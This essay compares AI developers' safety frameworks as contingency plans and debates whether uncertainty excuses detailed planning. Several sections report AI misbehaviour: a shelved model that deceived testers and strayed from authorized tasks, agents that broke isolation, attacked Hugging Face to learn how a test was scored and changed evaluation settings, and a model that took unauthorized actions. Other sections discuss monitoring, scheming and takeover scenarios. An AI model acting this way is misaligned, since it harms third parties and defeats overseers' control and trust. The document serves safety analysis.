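Developers' published safety frameworks are the main public evidence of which contingencies their leaders have prepared for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written something that resembles a branch, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each held back a model. Their branches are strongest for a model that could help someone build a weapon, weaker for AI that speeds up its own development, and weakest for a finished model that is too dangerous to release.

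### A branch that was ready in time

Anthropic's branch for chemical and biological weapons comes close to passing the five-part test. The trigger was the threshold for helping an amateur make such a weapon, and the company's evaluators tested each new model against it. Anthropic's policy page still includes an October 2024 outline of the protections the company was preparing (Anthropic, 2026). They included limits on who could use a model without the standard safeguards, automatic filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring for anything the filters missed, and a procedure for patching newly discovered jailbreaks. These protections were ready when Anthropic needed them for Claude Opus 4 seven months later.

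The branch worked less well after Anthropic had taken it. In August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Clausewitz would have called this friction. The company had chosen the right response and prepared it early, but someone still had to check that it was working.

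### From a promise to pause to a list of plans

Until February 2026 Anthropic also had a general branch for when its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy, first issued in September 2023, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The base plan was to keep building better models, and the branch was to pause until the safeguards caught up. An outsider could have judged whether the company had kept this promise. But Anthropic had not defined the safeguards for the highest levels of ability, so nobody could have said exactly what would end a pause at those levels.

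Anthropic loosened parts of this branch before it dropped the promise. In October 2024 it stopped naming its tests in advance and instead asked staff to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level of safeguards before its models reached that level.

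The company made these changes because it found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and that the three-month schedule made teams run tests often when they could have been improving them. A rule written too early can commit people to the wrong work in this way. But the changes also moved much of the detail from the written policy to the judgment of staff, who may find it hard to be strict when a release is due.

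Version 3 of Anthropic's scaling policy took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed the requirement to pause, as Firstpost reported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives a fuller argument. It says that if a careful developer stopped and others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2.

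This is a good argument for a branch that takes account of what competitors do, but a weaker one for having no required pause at all, because a company can pause briefly without losing its place among the leaders. Anthropic itself delayed training a model by at least six weeks in late 2026.

The policy now contains a table listing thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For models that could help an amateur make a known chemical or biological weapon, the company expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. It promises much less for AI that could automate research. It thinks a developer of such AI should be able to argue convincingly that state-backed hackers could not steal the model and use it to cause a catastrophe, that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse it that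 way, and that the model itself has no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own plans for that threshold are mostly projects that would help it make such an argument. It says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

An appendix restores a duty to delay in two situations, both of which involve a model past the automated-research threshold:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The duty lapses if it loses its lead.
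- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all the developers with such models can make that argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so as cheaply, but it does not promise to delay development to match it.

Both duties require Anthropic to know a great deal about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack this information. Neither covers what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are within months of one another and at least one has weak or unknown protections. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover, and since April the policy has stated clearly that the company is free to do so. But a branch would also need a plan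 for how to pause, just as military staff must plan the route for a retreat that their commander is always free to order.

### One threshold, followed through

The threshold for automated AI research is the best test of the new policy because Anthropic has announced reaching it. The company meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

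Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year the computing power used for training triples and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the company would make an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough to double the pace, because twice as much research does not always produce twice as much progress.

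Anthropic has had trouble telling how close its models are to the threshold. In February 2026 it admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each clearly stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, which was a sensible way to handle the doubt. By August its best task-based tests were saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

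METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. A trigger set at twice the earlier pace is hard to use when estimates vary that much.

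Outsiders also cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing the details could speed up the race that worries the company, but the public still has to rely on METR's word.

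Anthropic may have crossed the threshold earlier than it thought. The company's August risk report, which covered its models as of July 15, put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

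Zinner also compared three versions of a document that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26 the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the November 10 announcement concerned where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

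Anthropic wrote this trigger well. The company need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the policy to apply, so it can act on a forecast. If it had to wait for benchmark results, the faster research would already have happened, leaving no warning time. The drawback is that a forecast is less certain than a result.

The prepared action was much less complete. For this threshold, the policy lists ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, systematic checks of the models' alignment, better internal testing for jailbreaks, and risk reports with outside review. Anthropic had finished the jailbreak work on October 6, and METR had published its reviews five days before the announcement. The security projects were under way, but the central records were not due for another seven weeks, and the broadest security goal was not due until July 2027. The policy does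 not require the company to slow down while this work is unfinished.

It was also unclear which of the policy's other rules now applied. The duties to delay and the strictest rule on outside review apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that cross this threshold. Anthropic had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected, and had not publicly identified a model that crossed it. In the filing, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications", which a military staff would want to do before the trigger occurred.

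On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures that the policy did not require. First, the company had postponed the initial stage of training its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Second, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model to help improve its successors. Amodei attributed the training delay to caution and denied that an incident had caused it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial in a race" whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart.

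The 14-day wait begins when a model finishes training, which anyone can observe without having to measure acceleration. Its weakness is that it ends after a fixed time. Two weeks will help if staff use them to test the model and someone can extend the wait when the results are bad. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and he said Anthropic might lengthen the period. The training delay has a better end condition because it depends on the state of the company's protections, although Anthropic judges those itself.

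A supporter of the permissive reading could fairly say that Anthropic's leaders did something useful without a written branch. During the delay, the company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes also suggests how much work remained when the company met the threshold. Anthropic may yet write the missing branch, since it promised in its October roadmap to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

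### OpenAI's written halt and its shelved model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required the company to halt further development if a model reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement, meaning that it could carry out AI research without people. Development could resume once OpenAI had specified safeguards good enough for that level. One sign of reaching it would be an AI agent better than human research scientists. Another would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, or about four weeks, sustained for several months. The second sign would come late, because a company that waited three months to be sure of that pace would have built about three more generations.

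The same framework allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This is also a branch, with a clear trigger and some good conditions. But because a company can relax a rule in an afternoon while tightening security takes months, a developer that has prepared only for relaxing its rules will find that easier to choose.

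OpenAI reached a decision point in September 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

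The episode is good evidence that a test result can stop a release at a company under great commercial pressure. The trigger was a failure to meet a standard, the indicator was a set of tests that staff ran before the release date, and the action was not to release. Such a branch needs few resources, but it protects only the public, because a model that strays from its authorized tasks can still do damage inside the company during testing.

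### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had seen that happen two months earlier. During a test of cybersecurity skills in July 2026, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. That month some agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

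OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that allegation yet.

A branch for this contingency would have been fairly easy to write. The trigger could be any contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated, the indicator could be an automatic alert, and the action could be for whoever was on duty to end the test at once, on their own authority. The number of agents that joined in suggests that either nobody was watching for such contact or the people watching could not act on it quickly. OpenAI's 2025 framework would have given them little help, because it listed undermining safeguards among the abilities that the company was still studying and had set no thresholds for.

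OpenAI could still respond after the damage was done. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by early September both OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed temporary pauses in some advanced training over concerns about rogue agents. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Both companies were therefore able to stop training when they had to, but the pauses would not have prevented the incidents that led to them.

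### Google DeepMind, and the three frameworks compared

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 was organized around "critical capability levels." Its staff test models for early signs of each level, and when a model reaches one, they write a safety case, an argument that the risks are acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the case before release. Flynn and colleagues explained that in 2025 Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. This addition was important because such a model could do much of its harm before any customer used it.

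The framework also had a branch that ended without a planned action. It covered models that can reason well enough to undermine human control. Google DeepMind's first response was to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically. If a model became able to reason in ways that people could not monitor, the company said that further protections might be necessary and that developing them was a matter for research. Anthropic had once left a similar gap by not defining its ASL-4 safeguards. Google DeepMind could have filled its gap with a simple holding action, such as keeping that model away from the company's own code until the research succeeded.

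The table applies the five-part test to one contingency that all three frameworks cover, AI that greatly speeds up its own development. OpenAI has tightened its requirements since the edition shown here.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, or models could replace all the company's researchers | AI does AI research without people, or each new generation takes a fifth of the 2024 time | Progress speeds up substantially, or AI could replace any team that improves algorithms |
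| **Indicator** | Trends and forecasts, which are hard to read | Ability tests, plus a speed measure that comes late | Early-warning tests |
| **Decision-maker** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a person he designates, advised by a safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| **Prepared action** | Security, record-keeping and alignment projects, and risk reports; no required halt | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large internal use |
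| **Resources in time** | Partly; some work was unfinished when the company met the threshold | A halt needs few; resuming needs safeguards the company had not specified | No dates in the framework |

All three companies have specified who makes the decisions, which many organizations neglect to do. OpenAI comes closest to naming a deputy. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are already creating the danger. This is a useful check because the argument is tempting. But Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagree, which is most likely on the hardest decisions.

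### A model that nobody can safely release

A developer also needs sequels for when training ends. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others thought training should stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

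A model kept inside an AI company may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of its successors, and spies can still try to steal it. The company could also retrain the model, share it with a few vetted partners, lock it away or delete it. Each choice needs its own preparation. For example, retraining needs a test that shows whether it removed the fault or only taught the model to hide it, and locking the model away needs a secure place to store it.

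Anthropic has already used one of these sequels. In April 2026 it announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release, after the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in internal testing. For models used only internally, the policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that one poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. The company can keep using the model in the meantime. None of the three frameworks sets out how a company would choose between keeping such a model and deleting it.

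The companies have also published little about what would start a long pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. He adds that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a trigger of sorts, but it depends on people changing their minds after building a company on the opposite belief. He could strengthen it by describing a result that would change his mind, such as three successive models that learned to deceive their testers despite the company's best efforts to prevent it.

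Anthropic has been clearer about how a short pause ends. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that during Anthropic's summer pause, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned its training researchers to work on safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before it could return to its old job. Such exit criteria give everyone a reason to finish the safety work and make it harder for an impatient executive to declare the problem solved. A company could write them before the next incident, while nobody knows which team they will delay.

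A longer pause would raise questions that none of the frameworks covers. Anthropic now has public shareholders, and a developer that stopped releasing new models for a year might have to pay its staff and data centers out of savings. Its leaders should know how many months they could afford, because a company that would run out of money in the fourth month could not carry out a twelve-month pause.

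Published drills would show whether people can carry out the branches developers have written. Anthropic's comparison of its jailbreak-finding system with outside testers tested technology. Its policy requires an outside check, about once a year, that staff have followed its main procedures, but it does not require anyone to rehearse a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both had an unplanned rehearsal in the summer of 2026. Other developers could learn a lot if the two companies published how long it took to stop, who gave the order and what went wrong.

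### What the law adds

California's SB-53 requires a large frontier developer to describe how it sets and tests capability thresholds, reduces risks, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the developer chooses the thresholds and responses, so it could comply with a framework that leaves most contingency branches unwritten.

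The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it. Signatories define tiers of risk and the safeguards that each tier calls for. They also estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, which can be a range of dates, and state their assumptions. A company can compare this estimate with how long its safeguards will take to build to see whether it needs to start now.

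Under the code, signatories also commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and otherwise to take measures such as restricting or withdrawing it. They define acceptable risk themselves, but they must do so beforehand and send their framework to the EU's AI Office. Officials there can then ask why a developer has not budgeted for a safeguard that takes a year to build.

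### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, grades developers on more than their branches. For its AI Safety Index, it collects public documents and sends the companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company in several areas. One area, existential safety, includes whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling AI at or beyond human level. No company scored higher than a D in that area in the winter 2025 edition, and reviewers objected that the companies were racing to build such systems without explicit plans for controlling them. In the 2026 edition, reviewer David Krueger called the lack of progress "scandalous."

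These grades mostly measure a company's end-to-end account of how it would reach superintelligence safely, so a company could have an excellent branch for biological weapons and still deserve a D. The reviewers also worked mainly from public evidence, so a bad grade may mean that a company has not published its plans. The unpublished plans may be no better than the published ones, however. When METR saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, it concluded that the public version had understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

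## Does uncertainty excuse developers from detailed plans? The arguments premise by premise

AI companies have written some contingency branches but not others. Whether uncertainty excuses the gaps or makes them worse depends on the premises of two arguments, and some of those premises are much stronger than others.

### The excusing argument

The case for excusing developers runs roughly as follows:

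1. The future of AI is deeply uncertain.
2. Detailed plans for it will therefore turn out to be wrong.
3. Plans that will turn out to be wrong are not worth writing.
4. So developers need not write detailed plans.

Armed forces accept the first premise about war, and hardly anyone disputes it about AI. The second premise is true of some details. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded on December 4, 2025. He said that two or three years earlier, people liked the idea of training models on extra material about AI alignment so that the models could help with alignment research. By the time of the interview, opinion had nearly reversed, and researchers wanted to filter that material out. A company that had firmly committed to adding it would have regretted the promise.

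The third premise, that a wrong plan is worthless, is the weak one. Military staffs spend months on plans that they expect to change, and Eisenhower's famous remark that plans are worthless was advice to people who had already made plans. A plan can also be wrong in places and still be useful. Almost every company's annual budget is wrong by December, but a manager can use it in March to see that spending is off course. A plan is worthless only if its errors leave nothing usable, and uncertainty about the future does not show that every plan will be that bad.

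Anthropic accepts something like the first two premises but does not draw the conclusion. It says in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which protections will be enough. It therefore asks developers to make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time. It admits the drawback that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument. It still publishes dated safety goals and grades itself on them, so it evidently thinks an imperfect plan is worth writing.

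### Forecasting and iteration as the plan

A better version of the argument drops the third premise and replaces the detailed plan with a repeated planning process. Each time, the company forecasts what its next models will be able to do, works out what could go wrong, and prepares for it.

Shah is the clearest defender of this position. In an online discussion after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, he wrote that he did not think it made sense to "have a plan" in the sense that AI safety researchers usually mean. His plan, to the extent that he had one, was to keep forecasting capabilities and risks, work out how to address them, and iterate. He was speaking for himself, not necessarily for Google DeepMind. He told 80,000 Hours that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. If the team found the company unprepared for what was coming, the company might slow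 down, pause development or talk to governments.

A military planner would recognize iteration as planning, since military staffs also plan in stages and revise as they learn. But iteration works only if a company notices problems in time, can respond quickly, and survives its first serious mistake.

Shah is fairly optimistic that developers will see trouble in time. He shares his company's assumption of continuity, so he thinks they can learn a lot about the next model from tests of the previous one, with a margin for safety. He makes an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, which small changes in training could alter a great deal. He also accepts that automated research could speed up progress, so that a team on the same schedule would have to extrapolate further each time.

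The difficulty of responding quickly may be a bigger problem. In the same interview, Shah said that Google needs a single Gemini model to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, languages and safety. Changing the training to improve one can unexpectedly affect the others, so the company can make only a few safety improvements to the model at a time, and each takes a long time. It can change the filters around the model faster, but filters cannot fix everything. These delays are a good reason to start some preparations before a forecast shows that the company needs them.

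On surviving mistakes, Shah agrees that a company's methods must at some point work on AI systems that could take control from people, after being used only on systems that could not. He thinks this step is much smaller than the leap from today's models to superintelligence, because the company will have been adjusting its methods all along. He may be right, but the company cannot practice this step and learn from failing it.

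Shah's process already contains a branch, which is to slow down or pause if the company is not ready. The decision fairly clearly rests with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose view prevails if he disagrees with the advice of Shah's team. The branch still lacks a definition of "not ready" and a prepared way to pause, and writing those down would not require predicting the path to superintelligence.

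### Christiano's two answers

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI models from human feedback, can also be cited in support of excusing developers from detailed plans. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He wrote that a world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades earlier. Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. In disagreement 26, he doubted that surviving worlds have a plan in Yudkowsky's sense, and he thought Yudkowsky had no accurate picture of what successful plans look like.

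People who quote disagreement 26 should also quote agreement 18. There Christiano said the existing approach was to learn about alignment if it proved to be a real problem, and to improve methods along the way. But he thought it would be better to have a clearer plan further in advance if the problem was severe and emerged quickly. Researchers would still have to adapt, but would be much better off starting with "something that looks like it could work on paper."

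These answers are compatible because Christiano was rejecting the idea that survival depends on a plan good enough to satisfy Yudkowsky, and he still thought a rougher plan would help. He believed researchers could learn a great deal about alignment by iterating on experiments, and that Yudkowsky seemed to underrate this. But he pointed out that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. He thought people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions.

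Agreement 18 matters more now than it did in 2022, because one of its conditions was that the problem emerge quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, Christiano predicted in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that AI capabilities would improve much faster in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research. By his earlier reasoning, faster progress strengthens the case for a clearer plan.

Karnofsky (2023), in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction*, took a position between Shah's and Yudkowsky's. He preferred a "playbook" of four measures to a plan: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security. Each would help a little if it partly succeeded, even if people neglected the others. He thought this was enough for now. He also disclosed that his wife was the president of Anthropic, which is relevant because one of his measures was to support careful AI companies.

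Disagreement about whether AI will lead to disaster by default helps explain the dispute over plans. Karnofsky preferred a playbook because he thought people need a plan when they will fail by default, as someone who does nothing will not start a company. He believed humanity had a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even without much extra effort. Shah also finds catastrophic misalignment plausible but sees no convincing argument that it will happen by default. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is the default, so he sees a list of helpful measures as only slightly delaying it.

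Disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is affects how ambitious a plan has to be, but it matters less for branches, the contingency options built into a plan. Military staffs prepare for an enemy's most dangerous action even when they think another is more likely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 95 percent could both want a tested way to halt training.

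### The 2022 challenge

In December 2022 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment, though they disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. Rob Bensinger, a colleague who wrote up the challenge, asked each company for a plan, "possibly a branching one" if it expected to resolve crucial uncertainties later.

When Bensinger asked for plans, he already allowed for most of the argument that uncertainty excuses developers from making detailed ones. He wrote that nobody should expect everything to go as planned. He argued that a plan is important because it forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice conflicts between them. When new information changes an assumption, the company can see which decisions depended on it. He accepted that companies might blur sensitive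 details, for example to avoid giving away ideas that would help others build more capable AI.

Suppose one team at a company assumes that it will always be able to read a model's written reasoning, while another is designing a faster model that reasons in a form nobody can read. Even if both teams do good work and forecast their own problems every three months, they could miss the conflict until the second model was nearly finished. Someone writing a single plan for the company would probably notice it quickly.

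The challenge's claims about the companies were less well supported. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a plan, but the post's writers had not checked this with the companies first. One reader objected that he would be very surprised if either organization had done very little strategic thinking. Bensinger invited the companies to correct him and offered to publicize their replies.

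Both companies have since published much more. Introducing an interview with the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, Reed (2026) wrote that the leading companies by then had broadly similar plans for controlling superintelligence. Irving thought the combined methods could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. The complaint has therefore shifted from a lack of plans to a lack of good reasons to believe they will work. A company can answer that complaint only by stating what its plan assumes and how it will find out if the assumptions are false.

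### Start-ups, the atomic bomb and the Moon

Shah has argued that detailed roadmaps suit projects of up to about ten person-years of research but not large, complex ones. He also argues that start-ups, which likewise do new things, are usually advised not to rely on detailed roadmaps. His critics reply that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program surely had roadmaps.

Research on start-ups supports planning more than the usual advice does. In a study published in 2003, Frédéric Delmar and Scott Shane followed 223 new Swedish ventures and found that founders who planned were less likely to give up and developed their products faster. In 2010 Jan Brinckmann and two colleagues pooled dozens of studies of small firms and found that planning helped on average, though less in new firms than in established ones. This partly supports Shah, since new firms have less experience to base a plan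 on. Founders who plan may also be more careful and would have done better anyway.

A randomized trial avoids that last problem. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues gave 116 Italian start-ups ten training sessions and taught one group to write down the theory behind their business idea and test it rigorously. In results published in 2020, this group earned more and was more likely to switch to a different idea. Stating assumptions in advance seems to have made the founders better at changing course, which is what advocates of iteration value. The comparison with AI developers is limited because a failed start-up usually harms only its investors and staff.

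In May 1942, the Manhattan Project's scientific leaders had five ways to make the explosive material for a bomb and no certainty that any would work. Three separated a rare form of uranium, using gas diffusion, magnets or centrifuges. Two made plutonium in a reactor, with graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. The leaders recommended pursuing all five. James Conant, who oversaw the work, guessed that this would cost perhaps $500 million. The project cost about $2 billion, and its managers dropped the centrifuge within months. The plan badly underestimated the cost but was still useful because it kept enough routes open for some to succeed.

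The project also had something close to a branch for the bomb itself. Its designers first meant to use a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they learned that plutonium from their reactors would react too early for this to work. But a group started by Seth Neddermeyer had been studying implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with ordinary explosives, since 1943. The laboratory reorganized around implosion in the summer of 1944 and tested a bomb in July 1945. It might have lost many months if nobody had studied implosion until the gun design failed.

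The Apollo program supports part of each side's argument. President Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, but NASA did not settle on how to get there until July 1962. It compared sending one enormous rocket directly to the Moon, assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit, and sending a small lander down from lunar orbit, and chose the third. NASA therefore had no detailed plan at the start, but it had a list of the main problems and several credible ways to solve them.

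Apollo's detailed contingency plans came later, when engineers knew the equipment. In a simulation shortly before Apollo 11, flight controllers called off a landing because of a computer alarm that should not have stopped it. They then listed which alarms required them to abort. When similar alarms went off during the real landing in July 1969, the controllers quickly told the astronauts to continue. Controllers relying on talent alone would have had to work out what the alarm meant while the lander was descending.

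These are two famous successes, and plenty of well-planned projects have failed. The engineers also knew what success would look like. They could test a rocket engine by firing it, while nobody yet has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence is safe. The examples support listing the main problems early, pursuing several solutions, and adding detail as it becomes available, but not writing a complete schedule on the first day.

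Shah has replied that if a roadmap means a list of core problems and plausible solutions, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper already provides one. That is largely fair, although the paper leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Shah and his critics disagree less than it seems, and much of their remaining disagreement is about what happens when a proposed solution fails.

### The requiring argument

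The opposite argument uses military doctrine to demand more from developers:

1. Armed forces prepare a branch in advance when a response would take longer to make ready than the warning would allow.
2. People can name contingencies of this kind in AI development.
3. Developers have not prepared branches for them.
4. So a developer that followed military practice would write more branches.

With two corrections, the first premise fairly describes sensible military practice. Doctrine gives commanders no such formula, and armies sometimes neglect branches they need, as the United States did in Iraq.

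The third premise is true of some contingencies and false of others. For example, Anthropic had its protections against biological weapons ready on time, but none of the three leading companies' frameworks explains how to choose between keeping and deleting a model that is too dangerous to release. Critics are therefore wrong to claim that developers have no branches, though they are often right when they name a specific one that is missing.

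The second premise deserves the most suspicion, because the contingencies that matter most may be ones nobody has imagined. A company could write fifty branches and still lack the one it needs. But many surprises call for the same response. Even if a company doesn't foresee how a model will escape its controls, it can prepare to shut down every copy, preserve the evidence and warn other developers. The best test of the premise is whether anyone has written useful branches for advanced AI, and several people outside the companies have tried.

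### Branching plans from outside the companies

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with misalignment. Less political will means less time for safety work before competitors catch up.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
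| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. He concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on companies' leaders and staff. His plans make good branches because people can observe the conditions that separate them. A company will know roughly whether governments have agreed on a slowdown and how far behind its competitors are, even if it cannot tell how hard alignment will be.

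*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a more detailed version of Plan C by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover. The company first prepares, until AI makes its research labor about three times as productive. It then uses its models for safety work while guarding against possible scheming. Next it pauses, using most of its lead for safety work. Finally, it hands management of further AI development to AI systems that it has good reason to trust.

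By default, the pause begins when the company's models are capable enough to take over that work, whether or not they are trustworthy. The roadmap lists reasons to depart from this default. The company might pause earlier if it could no longer control its models, if it had an unusually large lead, or if its security was so bad that competitors could steal its progress anyway. It might continue past that point if it had a very reliable way to prevent scheming. There are also alternatives to handing over control, including letting a competitor overtake the company while it works only on safety.

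The roadmap is clear evidence for the second premise because it names contingencies and attaches a different action to each. It would still fail a strict test of a usable branch, because nobody is sure how to measure the point at which the pause should begin, and the plan depends on company leaders who would really give up their lead. The roadmap calls itself a very rough draft and concedes that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover". It recommends the plan for a company with little time, but does not claim that the plan would make that company safe.

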